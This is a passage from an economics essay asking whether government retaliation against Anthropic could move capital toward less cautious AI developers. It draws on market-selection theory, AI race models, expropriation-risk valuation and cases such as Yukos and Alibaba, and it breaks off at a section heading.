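*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes a similar argument that Milton Friedman made in 1953. He wrote that a business whose behaviour happens to be profitable gains resources to expand, while others shrink unless they receive resources from outside. That exception covers most of the frontier AI industry. Investors can keep a developer growing through years of losses, so current profits are weak evidence of which developers will survive.

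Blume and Easley analysed companies that fund themselves from their own earnings separately from those that raise money in capital markets. When companies can only reinvest what they earn, those that maximise profit drive out the rest under reasonable conditions, although prices may cycle indefinitely. When companies can raise outside capital, the market selects among investors, and each company's fortunes depend on those of the people who believe in it. An unprofitable company can last as long as its backers have money, and in some examples backers with mistaken beliefs grow richer over time.

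The theory depends on whether investors with accurate beliefs end up with the money. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* that they do if investors are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley (2007) explain why in *Market Competition and Selection*. Investors in such a market give up wealth in the futures they consider impossible in exchange for more in the futures they expect, so only those who were right have anything left in the future that arrives. This can fail in incomplete markets, where optimists may push prices so high that better-informed investors reasonably spend their money instead of saving it and gradually lose their influence on prices.

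Investors in AI face an incomplete market. Until November 2026, a fund that thought political retaliation would cripple Anthropic could decline to buy its shares but could not bet against them on a stock exchange. Many large investors also own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losses from misjudging one company leave them with less to invest in the other. Investors could misjudge the cost of retaliation for years before the market corrected them. Even a complete market would reward investors for accurate beliefs about returns, not about the harm that an AI system might do to people who own no shares.

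Selection can have a lasting effect on the industry's caution only if developers' commitments differ for long enough that the effects of investors' choices between them accumulate. The difference must also affect profits, or what investors believe about profits. Caution could raise profits as well as lower them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AI companies' commercial strategies can lead customers to demand more safety or less. If businesses prefer a supplier with strict commitments, the extra sales could outweigh what the supplier loses in government contracts.

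Finally, rivals must be unable to copy whatever makes a company successful. Alchian expected managers who face uncertainty to imitate successful companies, which turns selection into adaptation. This matters especially for usage restrictions, because a developer can delete one from its terms of service in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model or replacing a safety team takes much longer. If investors start to favour companies without restrictions, a restricted developer that cares mainly about money will drop its restrictions before it loses much capital. Selection would then act mostly on the developers that refuse to change.

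### Adding a penalty to a race model

In race models, companies choose their level of caution in response to one another. In the standard model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

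A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small a team can overtake a more skilled rival by cutting corners.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case no team knows any capability, including its own, so all choose the same level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, x. This raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e, so the team gains x × safety × e/μ. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which costs it x/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

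safety = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With four teams, three quarters of races end in disaster. If there are two teams and they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution and there is no disaster.

In many cases, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows its rival is close.

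Armstrong and colleagues did not include a penalty on caution, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a government makes every unit of safety cost a team 1 + k units of speed instead of one, for example by delaying permits for companies that test their models longer. A cut in safety now raises a team's chance of winning by more, and the same calculation gives

safety = μ/((1 + k) × e × n)

For two teams with μ = 1, e = 1 and k = 0.25, the penalty lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 60%. Both teams still win half the time, so the added risk comes entirely from adaptation.

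The US government's measures against Anthropic were more like a penalty that takes money from one company and so reduces its capability. They did not penalize Anthropic for each extra month of testing, because a ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons does not slow down its research. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins. It sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it.

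Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.3 and e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a government then reduces the leader's capability by 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%, though it still wins. If the government reduces the runner-up's capability by 0.2 instead, the lead grows to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. In this model, whether a penalty makes the race safer depends on whether the penalised company is ahead or behind.

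Some experimental evidence suggests that a punished company that falls behind would itself take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were lagging in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Because the experiment used a game rather than companies with boards and published policies, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

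In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, all teams have the same preferences and differ in caution only because they differ in capability or in what they know. The model therefore cannot represent selection in which a developer that is cautious by conviction loses to one that is not. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer because it includes some participants that act safely, pay a cost and develop more slowly, and others that skip precautions. Retaliation would add to that cost.

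In that model, the risk also falls only on the unsafe participants. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues instead assume a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that bears the harm from its own accidents may fail and leave the market to more careful rivals, but accidents give careful companies no such advantage if everyone shares the harm equally.

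Under other models, retaliation could do harm by making promises less believable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well. But rivals have less reason to respond to a commitment that a government might force the company to abandon. In the model, having fewer companies also makes the race safer, so if retaliation drove out a cautious developer, that loss would have to be weighed against the slower race.

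Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a related result for two companies deciding when to stop advancing. Past a certain level of risk, each would rather stop if the other does too. If both are rational, know this about each other and can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that level. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or each doubts that the other is rational enough ever to stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Stopping is permanent in their model, but a government could press a company to start again, which would give its rival another reason for doubt. These results concern commitments about development, whereas the Pentagon was objecting to restrictions on use.

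### Whether a handful of companies is too few

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that companies compete and sometimes die but do not evolve in any strong sense. Evolution builds complex features only if traits pass accurately from parent to offspring over many generations. In his example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Companies have few offspring, and much of their character comes from particular leaders, who cannot be copied. Bankruptcy eliminates some incompetent companies, but he considers this a single round of selection, too weak to explain how the survivors work. The frontier AI industry seems especially unlikely to evolve in this sense, because it has only a few giant developers and hardly any generations.

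A reader's reply below the essay shows why this does not defeat the retaliation argument. Selection can have dramatic results in a single step if the important trait already exists. The reader imagined self-copying machines with a switch that stops them from multiplying. One machine with a faulty switch could overrun the rest without anything complex having to evolve first. Likewise, the retaliation argument requires only that some existing developers are less cautious than others and that money moves towards them. Markets don't have to produce a new kind of reckless company over many generations. In the invented industry, a single move of ten percentage points away from A lowered the average by 0.45.

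Small numbers make it much harder to tell selection from luck. Three developers can be ranked by a year's growth in six ways, so if caution had no effect on growth, the least cautious would still grow fastest and the most cautious slowest one time in six. Alchian made a similar point about old companies with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping once the players drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Anyone who met only those players might credit them with remarkable skill. Alchian concluded that a company's long survival proves nothing until one knows how many companies started out.

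With so few developers, a correlation between caution and funding, positive or negative, would be weak evidence of selection pressure. Evidence about why individual investors and customers made their decisions can be stronger. The small number of developers also gives each one more influence on the industry average. If one developer holds 40% of the industry's capital, a single government decision about it can shift that average further than hundreds of decisions about small companies.

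## Expropriation risk and what it does to a company's value

Retaliation gives investors a reason to move their money only if it makes a company worth less. Economists have studied such losses for decades, mostly in mines, oil fields and factories that foreign companies built in poorer countries. They call the danger expropriation risk, which is the chance that a government takes a company's assets or income, either openly or through rules, taxes or exclusion.

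### From seizure to exclusion

Open seizure used to be common. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up ownership, according to *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990). Some governments took the firms outright, while others forced a sale or a new contract. The firms' book value was 4.4% of all foreign-owned business in those countries. There were no major cases after 1978, at least up to when the paper was written.

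Governments turned to quieter methods, gradually taking value from a project through taxes, regulation or legal changes. *Political Risk and International Valuation* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2015) calls this "creeping expropriation" and notes that multinational companies now worry more about broken contracts, surprise royalties and limits on taking profits out of the country than about losing the asset itself. Rich democracies do some of this too. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, after the oil companies had already invested in the fields.

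For a technology company, the most likely forms of creeping expropriation are exclusion, forced licensing and selective enforcement. Exclusion removes income that the company's property would have earned, even though the government takes none of the property itself. Under forced licensing, the owner keeps its technology but has to supply it on terms it has refused, as Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic do under the Defense Production Act. Selective enforcement means pursuing one company for conduct that the authorities tolerate in others.

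A fall in a company's share price can show how much a government's action hurt the company, but not whether the action was retaliation. A fine costs shareholders the same amount whether it punishes a real offence or a speech that annoyed the government.

### Why governments usually hold back

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company builds a mine, the government needs the company's money and skill, so it offers good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can demand more.

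Thomas and Worrall turned this into a model in which the bargain repeats every year. The company invests, and output depends on how much it invested and on luck. The government then decides how much of the output the company may keep, and no court can stop it from taking everything. If it does, the company never invests again. The government holds back only if

its share today + the discounted value of its future shares ≥ everything it could seize today

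Suppose a government could either seize $100 million from a company today, or collect $10 million now and every year afterwards as long as it leaves the company alone. If it discounts the future at 8% a year, the later payments are worth $125 million, so it doesn't seize the money. At 15%, they are worth about $67 million, so it does. A minister who expects to leave office in four years and doesn't care what happens afterwards would count only $40 million in total.

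In the model, companies protect themselves by investing less at first than they would without the risk, because a larger investment is more tempting to seize. They also delay the government's share, so that the government always has more to gain by waiting than by seizing assets. Investment then grows over time and in some cases reaches the level it would have had without the risk. The temptation to seize is strongest when output is high. Tomz and Wright (2008) likewise find that opportunistic governments are most tempted in booms, although desperate governments may seize assets in bad times. Which motive is stronger depends on how much a government's leaders dislike risk.

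A threat to withdraw investment or aid also loses its force once somebody has carried it out. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka because it had nationalised some petrol distribution facilities owned by American companies. Sri Lanka had no aid left to lose, and went on to nationalise nearly all the rest.

Some researchers doubt that a company's bargaining position with a government always weakens over time. Thomas and Worrall cite a study of the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them. An AI developer may gain the same protection as customers build its models into their work.

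The theory needs some adjustment to fit a government that punishes a domestic company for refusing its terms. The Pentagon stands to gain the contract terms it wanted and more obedient suppliers in future, but not the sales that Anthropic loses. In return, it gives up a product it was using and may discourage investment in the whole industry. Much of this harm falls on other agencies and later governments, so the officials who make the decision may give it too little weight.

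### From a yearly risk to a lower valuation

A short calculation turns this risk into a price. Let C be the cash a company will generate for its owners over the next year, g the rate at which that cash grows, and r the yearly return investors require. Investors who value the company at V want a return of rV. They get the cash, C, and the growth in the company's value, gV. If there is a chance h each year that a government destroys a fraction d of the value, they also lose hdV a year on average. Hence

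rV = C + gV − hdV

and so

V = C/(r − g + hd)

With a discount rate (r) of 12% and a growth rate (g) of 7%, a company that faces no political risk is worth 20 times its yearly cash flow. If it faces a 5% chance each year of losing 20% of its value, the average loss is only 1% a year, but its value falls by one sixth, to 16.7 times cash flow. The drop is this large because investors expect to bear that loss every year they own the company, and most of its value comes from cash flows far in the future.

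If the risk ends after three years, the value falls by only about 2.7%. That is a little less than three yearly losses of 1%, because investors collect some of the cash before any loss occurs. For a risk that lasts T years, the proportion of value lost is

hd/(r − g + hd) × (1 − e^(−(r − g + hd)T))

The table applies this to three invented companies. Each faces the same average loss of 1% a year, and investors require a 12% return from each.

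| Yearly growth | Value without the risk | Fall if the risk lasts 3 years | Fall if it lasts 10 years | Fall if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 × cash flow | 2.6% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 7% | 20 × cash flow | 2.7% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 50 × cash flow | 2.9% | 8.6% | 33.3% |

Fast growth makes a company's value much more sensitive to a permanent risk of expropriation, because more of that value depends on distant years. It makes almost no difference to the effect of a three-year risk, since even a slow-growing company earns most of its value after the risk has ended. Growth also gives the government more reason not to expropriate, because it has more future benefits to lose.

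How long investors expect the hostility to last therefore matters more than almost anything else about it. The Trump administration had a little under three years left in office when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If investors expect the hostility to end with the administration, the three-year column applies. But if the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 Act stands, every later administration could use it too. The risk could also fade gradually. Bekaert and colleagues suggest modelling the yearly probability of a political crisis as shrinking at a constant rate. If the 5% chance in the example halved every year, the company growing at 7% would lose a little under 2% of its value.

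If the invented figures for the company growing at 7% applied to Anthropic, which was valued at about $1.75 trillion, a three-year risk would have reduced its value by about $50 billion and a permanent risk by about $350 billion. The smaller loss would be almost impossible to detect in the price of a company whose valuation had risen by about 80% in six months. The formula is also only a rough guide for such a company, because it assumes steady growth forever and gives absurdly high values when growth is close to the required return.

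### Expected losses and required returns

The calculation treats political risk as an expected loss and leaves investors' required return unchanged. Bekaert and colleagues argue that this is usually correct. An investor with holdings around the world can spread the risk that one government will act against one project, and so has no reason to demand a higher return for bearing it. The required return should rise only if political trouble tends to occur when the investor's other holdings are doing badly.

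To test this, they compared the stock markets of politically risky and safer emerging countries from 1998 to 2013. The riskier markets earned somewhat higher returns, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers call the evidence mixed and say their test may have been too weak to find an effect.

Many companies nevertheless add a country's sovereign spread to the return they require. This spread is the extra interest the country pays on its dollar bonds compared with the US government. Bekaert and colleagues found that political risk explains less than a third of the variation in these spreads, so companies that add the whole spread count other risks twice. The researchers give the example of a Pakistani power station on sale for $500 million. With no allowance for political risk, its future cash flows are worth $832 million. With the full spread added, they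 are worth $493 million, and the purchase loses money. With only a narrow estimate of the political part added, which implies a 2.3% yearly chance of losing everything, they are worth $678 million, and the purchase makes sense.

An investor who has already lowered their forecast of Anthropic's profits to account for government retaliation counts that risk twice by also demanding a higher return for it. Funds that own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI can partly offset the loss from a punishment that sends customers from one to the other, but owning both does not protect them if a government turns against AI developers in general.

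Investment tends to be higher where political risk is lower. In *Political Risk Spreads*, Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues found that a fall of one percentage point in the political part of the spread is associated with a 12% rise in net foreign direct investment. This is a correlation, and a country that becomes politically safer may improve in other ways at the same time. The finding also doesn't show how investors respond when a government threatens a single company, since they can move their money to other companies in the same country.

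### Yukos and the companies that resembled it

Russia's campaign against the oil company Yukos shows how investors react when a government singles out one company. From 2003, prosecutors arrested its leading shareholders and managers. The authorities then issued tax bills so large that the company lost its oil fields, most of them to state-owned Rosneft. *Is Political Risk Company-Specific?*, by Sonin and Goriaev, is an event study of the affair.

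Yukos shares fell significantly on news of action against its managers, even though such cases did not formally concern the company. The famous arrests alone did not account for this result. Investors evidently saw the series of individual prosecutions, correctly, as a threat to the business.

The news also affected other Russian companies, and Sonin and Goriaev found that the shares of less transparent ones were more sensitive to it. A likely reason is that investors who cannot see how a company acquired its assets or paid its taxes cannot tell whether prosecutors could bring a similar case against it.

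This matters for the argument about capital moving to rivals. If investors think a government punished Anthropic for its usage restrictions, they should mark down every developer with similar restrictions and favour those without them. If they think the government punished it for poor political relations, they should mark down developers that have quarrelled with the administration, even those with lax policies. Only the first response directly disadvantages developers for being cautious. The Yukos losses are a poor guide to how much investors would lose in an American case, however, because Russian courts gave the company little protection and its shareholders lost almost everything.

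### Ant Group and China's platform companies

China's campaign against its internet companies is an example closer to the AI industry. In November 2020 the authorities stopped Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, from listing in Hong Kong and Shanghai two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest ever and valued Ant at about $310 billion, according to *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020). Shares in Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, fell 8.1% in New York on the day of the suspension and 9.6% in Hong Kong the next day, according to *Ant Group’s record IPO suspended* (Financier Worldwide, 2020).

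Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier, and many observers took the halt as a punishment. According to Jo, in *Chinese Financial Authorities Explain Ant Group IPO Delay*, the securities regulator said instead that changes in financial technology regulation could significantly affect Ant's structure and sources of revenue. That concern was plausible, since Alipay was issuing about a tenth of all Chinese consumer loans other than mortgages, as Euromoney's *Shanghai Stock Exchange delays Ant’s IPO* reported. As in Anthropic's case, there was a plausible public reason alongside signs of anger, and the fall in Alibaba's shares doesn't show how much investors were reacting to each.

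A week later the government published draft antitrust rules for internet platforms, and Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan lost a combined $260 billion in market value in two days, according to Fortune (2020). On 24 December the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba for forcing merchants to choose between its shopping sites and its rivals'. The following April it fined the company $2.78 billion, the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history.

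*The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) measured how Alibaba's shares moved around each announcement, after adjusting for the wider market. When the regulator opened the investigation, the Hong Kong shares fell by between 8.6% and 18.2%, depending on the method. When it announced the fine, the shares rose by as much as 7.3%, because investors had feared something worse. Over the whole investigation, the shares did 17% to 25% worse than expected, and the fine accounted for only 1.8% of that loss. The paper also compared Alibaba with a weighted combination of similar companies, and estimated that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margins by 7% to 9%.

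The official penalty was therefore a tiny part of what investors thought the affair would cost. Adding up Anthropic's lost Pentagon contracts, the largest of which was worth at most $200 million, could similarly understate the cost of the measures against it. But the ratio of penalty to expected cost in Alibaba's case does not apply directly to Anthropic, because Alibaba also had to abandon a profitable practice across its main business, while Anthropic can keep selling to almost everyone else on its existing terms.

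Researchers disagree about whether the rivals benefited. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that opening an investigation in China raised the share prices of the target's competitors, and that ending one lowered the share prices of other leading platforms involved in the same practice. Khoo and colleagues found that only some of Alibaba's competitors gained when the investigation into it began. Over the whole investigation, JD.com, its closest rival, did 17% to 20% worse than expected, almost as badly as Alibaba. A wider group of competitors lost 8% to 12%.

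Investors may have moved towards Alibaba's rivals in the short term, but the later losses seem to reflect more a fear for the whole industry. Zhao notes in *Regulating big tech in China* that an index of Chinese internet companies fell by 52.2% between February 2021 and March 2022. The Alibaba case was not the only cause, because the government was also changing other rules at the time, including those on data.

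### Where Chinese venture capital went

Although existing investors lost money as share prices fell, new venture investment in China reached a record $130.6 billion in 2021, about 50% more than in 2020, according to Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). Caixin's *China Venture Capital Deals Shrink Amid Regulatory Concerns* (2021) had reported a drop that summer in deals involving foreign venture investors, which raised $4.7 billion in July but only $800 million in August, up to the 25th.

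The total combines industries that fared differently. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compares 41 Chinese industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not, before and after new antitrust guidelines took effect in February 2021. In the first group, monthly investments fell by 22.7% relative to the second, and the number of new companies fell by 17.4%. The decline was mostly in early-stage funding. The figures in their journal article, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, are for the number of investments, so they are compatible with a record amount of money invested.

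A Leiden University lecturer writing for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, points out that the campaign left robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology and business software nearly or completely untouched. Investors could put their money in those industries and stay in China. If some did, the comparison by Rong and colleagues overstates the overall damage, because an investment that moves from an exposed industry to an unexposed one widens the gap between them by twice its size without changing the total.

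The fall in new companies is perhaps the most relevant result, because it resembles the effect that share prices and funding totals don't capture. New companies in the exposed industries were also less likely to copy the big platforms' business models. Founders seem to have avoided whatever might attract the regulator's attention, and AI founders might avoid usage restrictions for the same reason.

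### What political favour is worth

A government can also distort competition by favouring a company's rivals. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) tried to measure what such favour was worth in Indonesia under President Suharto. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections. Fisman followed the share prices of 79 of their companies through six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard rumours that Suharto was ill.

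In all six episodes, the better connected companies did worse, and the gap was larger when the rumour was more alarming. For every 1% that the market fell because of the rumour, each extra point on the connection scale went with a further fall of 0.28% in a company's share price. Connected companies did not do worse when the market fell for other reasons, such as the floating of the currency in 1997, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news.

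None of the rumours came true, so Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly. Their most common answer was 20%. On that assumption, the best connected companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more of their value than the least connected. He acknowledges that this estimate extrapolates far beyond the events he observed.

Connections seem to be worth much less in most places. Faccio and Parsley (2007) found that when politicians around the world died suddenly, companies headquartered in their home towns lost 1.7% of their value on average. A shared home town is a much looser tie than Suharto's with his children's companies, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Fisman also describes an American case. When Senator Henry Jackson died unexpectedly, companies with ties to him lost a little value, and those with ties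 to his successor on the Senate Armed Services Committee gained a little.

An AI developer on good terms with the administration could therefore find it easier to raise money than a restrained rival, even if the government took no action against the rival. But a political connection lasts only while the politician holds power. If investors expect an advantage in government contracts to disappear in three years, it adds little to a company's value, for the same reason that a three-year threat does little to reduce it.

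### Which of an AI developer's assets a government can reach

A mine stays where it is and can produce for decades, whoever runs it. Few of an AI developer's assets are like that.

| Asset | What a government could do | What limits the gain or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Demand a copy, or compel the company to supply the model | Newer models soon overtake a copy |
| Data centres | Seize or tax them, or withhold permits and power | Many belong to cloud companies, which the government also needs |
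| Access to customers | Exclude the company, or restrict exports | Other customers remain, and courts may narrow the measure |
| Staff | Refuse visas | Employees can resign, and nobody can order them to have good ideas |
| Company shares | Block a listing or a sale | A company with large cash reserves can wait |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. They are a company's most valuable product and the easiest to copy. A government that obtained them could run the model on its own chips, and the company would lose only control. But the government would still need the developer's staff to produce the next version. Thomas and Worrall list similar defences among older multinationals, which chose technology that was hard to run without their help or kept innovating. Chemical companies built their plants in stages, though this was less efficient,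 so that they always had something new to offer a government that pressed them.

That defence works against a government that wants to use the technology, but not against one willing to give it up to make an example of the company. In that case, staff who can leave easily are also a weakness, because they could take much of the company's value with them.

Data centres fit Vernon's theory best because nobody can move them once they are built. But a developer that rents its computing capacity faces greater danger from its contracts. Anthropic will owe much of its roughly $800 billion in compute commitments even if its sales fall short of expectations. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of revenue and has committed to $80 billion of costs. If a government deprives it of 5% of its revenue, its profit falls by 25%, from $20 billion to $15 billion. The d in the valuation formula can therefore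 be several times the share of sales lost.

Governments can also keep owners from getting their money out by blocking a sale. Chinese regulators vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, citing controls on technology exports, according to the *Platform Papers* blog. American export controls are a milder form of the same power, since they reduce the number of customers a developer can sell to.

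### How courts and allied investors change the estimate

American courts can protect a company at least partly, unlike in Thomas and Worrall's model, where no court can because the government is sovereign. They may stop a measure before it does much damage, as Judge Lin did with Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, or narrow it to what the law allows.

Suppose a ban of that breadth would destroy 20% of a company's value, and an exclusion limited to defence work only 2%. Under the formula, a company growing at 7% loses 16.7% of its value if it faces a permanent 5% yearly chance of the ban. If investors trust the courts to reduce every such ban to the narrow exclusion, the loss is about 2%. A court can therefore protect most of a company's value by blocking the broad ban, even if it upholds the narrow exclusion.

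Studies of antitrust cases are consistent with this but do not prove it. Huang and colleagues found that European and American actions against US internet platforms had only minor effects on their value, unlike the Chinese investigations. Zhao, one of the researchers, explains that Western cases take longer and pass through the courts, so investors can infer little about the outcome when an investigation opens. The Chinese authority also has more discretion. But American antitrust officials were mostly applying familiar law, and investors could reasonably worry more about an administration that announces penalties on social media.

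Courts cannot make a government buy from a company, and an appeal can take years, so legal protection is worth less to a developer without Anthropic's cash reserves.

Powerful investors also offer protection. Thomas and Worrall assume that a threatened company stands alone, because its home government and other multinationals usually give it little help. The US government depends on several of Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders for cloud services and chips. Hegseth's ban would have forced the military contractors among them to choose between the Pentagon and a company in which they had invested billions. If they had chosen Anthropic, the government would have struggled to replace them, so enforcing the ban risked harming the government itself.

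The same companies also have a great deal to lose by defying the government, because they need its contracts and export licences. Officials can therefore use these companies to pressure Anthropic.

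## Regulatory uncertainty and investment

If investors expect a hostile government to cost a company 2% of its profits every year, they can offer a lower price and invest anyway. Their decision is harder when they don't know which rules will apply, to whom, or when. This regulatory uncertainty can hold back investment even if the rules turn out to be mild, because an investor who waits may learn what the rules are before committing any money.

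The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost had a known maximum value, but the effect on its business with military contractors was less clear. For almost four weeks in 2026, from Hegseth's post to Judge Lin's first order, those contractors couldn't tell whether they could do any business with Anthropic.

### The value of waiting

In 1983 the economist Ben Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty gives companies a reason to delay projects that are costly to undo (recounted in Baker, Bloom and Davis, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, 2016). The same applies to taking on workers if hiring and firing are costly. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in a 1994 book, treating the chance to invest like a financial option that its owner may use now, later or never. A company that invests gives up that option, so the project has to earn enough to cover the value of waiting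 as well as its own cost.

Suppose a developer can build a data centre for $100 million but could never resell it. Next year the government will choose either a lenient rule or a strict one, and the two are equally likely. The data centre will earn $16 million a year forever under the lenient rule and $6 million a year under the strict one, starting a year after the developer pays for it. The developer discounts future money at 10% a year.

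If the developer builds now, it can expect to earn $11 million a year on average, which is worth $110 million today. The project is worth $10 million after costs, so by the usual test the developer should go ahead. But if it waits a year, it can see which rule the government chooses and build only if the rule is lenient. The project would then be worth $60 million next year, or about $55 million today. Since the chance of a lenient rule is 50%, waiting is worth about $27 million, which is $17 million more than building now. By waiting, the developer avoids a 50% chance of losing $40 million and gives up only about $3 million, because any profits arrive a year later.

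Suppose the government instead announces today that the data centre will earn a fixed $10.5 million a year. This is worse for the developer than the average of the two uncertain rules, but the developer builds at once because building now is worth $5 million and waiting is worth only $4.5 million. A known hostile act makes a project less valuable but gives the developer no reason to delay it. A harsh, predictable rule can therefore lead to more investment this year than a milder, unpredictable one.

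The argument depends on how hard the investment is to reverse. AI developers can rent out spare chips, but they can't recover what they spent on training a model, and they still have to pay for long computing contracts whatever the government decides.

Uncertainty can also encourage investment, and *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023) lists several theories that predict this. In some, projects take so long to build that a company that waits for the uncertainty to clear may miss the most profitable years. In others, an early investment gives a company the chance to expand if conditions turn out well, while limiting its losses to what it has already spent. Both descriptions fit frontier AI, so theory alone doesn't settle whether developers facing uncertain rules will spend less.

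### Newspaper indices and elections

Nobody can observe policy uncertainty directly, so Baker and colleagues estimated it from ten leading US newspapers by counting the articles each month that contained a word for uncertainty, a word for the economy and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". To check the method, they had people read 12,000 articles, and the index based on these readings closely matched the automated one. The automated index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012.

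"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" compares listed US companies that sold a lot to the federal government with those that sold little, using data on about 21,600 companies from 1985 to 2012. For a company that made a quarter of its sales to the government, the rise in policy uncertainty from 2006 to 2012 was associated with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the typical rate. Growth in its workforce fell by 4.6 percentage points, but its sales did not fall significantly. This fits the theory that uncertainty leads companies to put off building and hiring, since they can do so while still selling what they already make.

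By this estimate, uncertainty about Anthropic's own defence sales should hardly matter to its investment. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or less than 0.3% of the company's revenue in 2026. Scaling the estimate down to that share gives a fall in the investment rate of under 0.01 percentage points. But this calculation leaves out any business that Anthropic might lose because its customers sell to the Pentagon.

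*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) also used a news-based index and found a stronger link between uncertainty and lower investment at companies whose investments were harder to reverse and at those that depended more on government spending. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016) reports that, in a sample of 10,278 US companies from 1987 to 2013, a doubling of uncertainty was associated with a fall of about 8.7% in investment rates. The researchers estimate that uncertainty may explain about a third of the 32% fall in investment between 2007 and 2009.

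Companies delay much of this investment rather than cancel it. Gulen told Purdue University (2017) that the effect worsens for four or five quarters and that companies catch up once the uncertainty ends, although this takes two to three years. Companies in most industries can survive such a delay, but an AI developer that stopped buying chips for two years would probably fall far behind.

Frontier developers may also be too large for these averages to apply to them. The working paper *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* found that policy uncertainty did not seem to affect investment by the largest fifth or so of listed companies.

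Akey and colleagues raise the more basic objection that journalists write more about policy and uncertainty when the economy is weak, and companies invest less at such times anyway. They split each of twelve text-based measures of uncertainty into a part that recent economic conditions could explain and a remainder. Economic conditions explained more than half of the variation in most of the measures, and only the explained part predicted lower investment. The remainder still rose around events such as the 9/11 attacks and presidential elections, but it had no effect on investment in most tests and occasionally a positive one.

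This makes the 8.7% figure a poor basis for predicting what would happen if a government became erratic during a boom, as in 2026. Uncertainty could still be harmful. Akey and colleagues accept that the part tied to the economy may contain real uncertainty, which their method cannot separate from the effects of a downturn.

Elections provide a better test, because most take place on dates that don't depend on the state of the economy. In *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) used a worldwide sample from 1980 to 2005 and found that investment falls around national elections. Countries vote at different times, so companies in countries without an election can show what investment would otherwise have been. But a company has less to gain by waiting out a dispute with its government than by waiting out an election, because it doesn't know when the dispute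 will be settled.

### Political risk at individual companies

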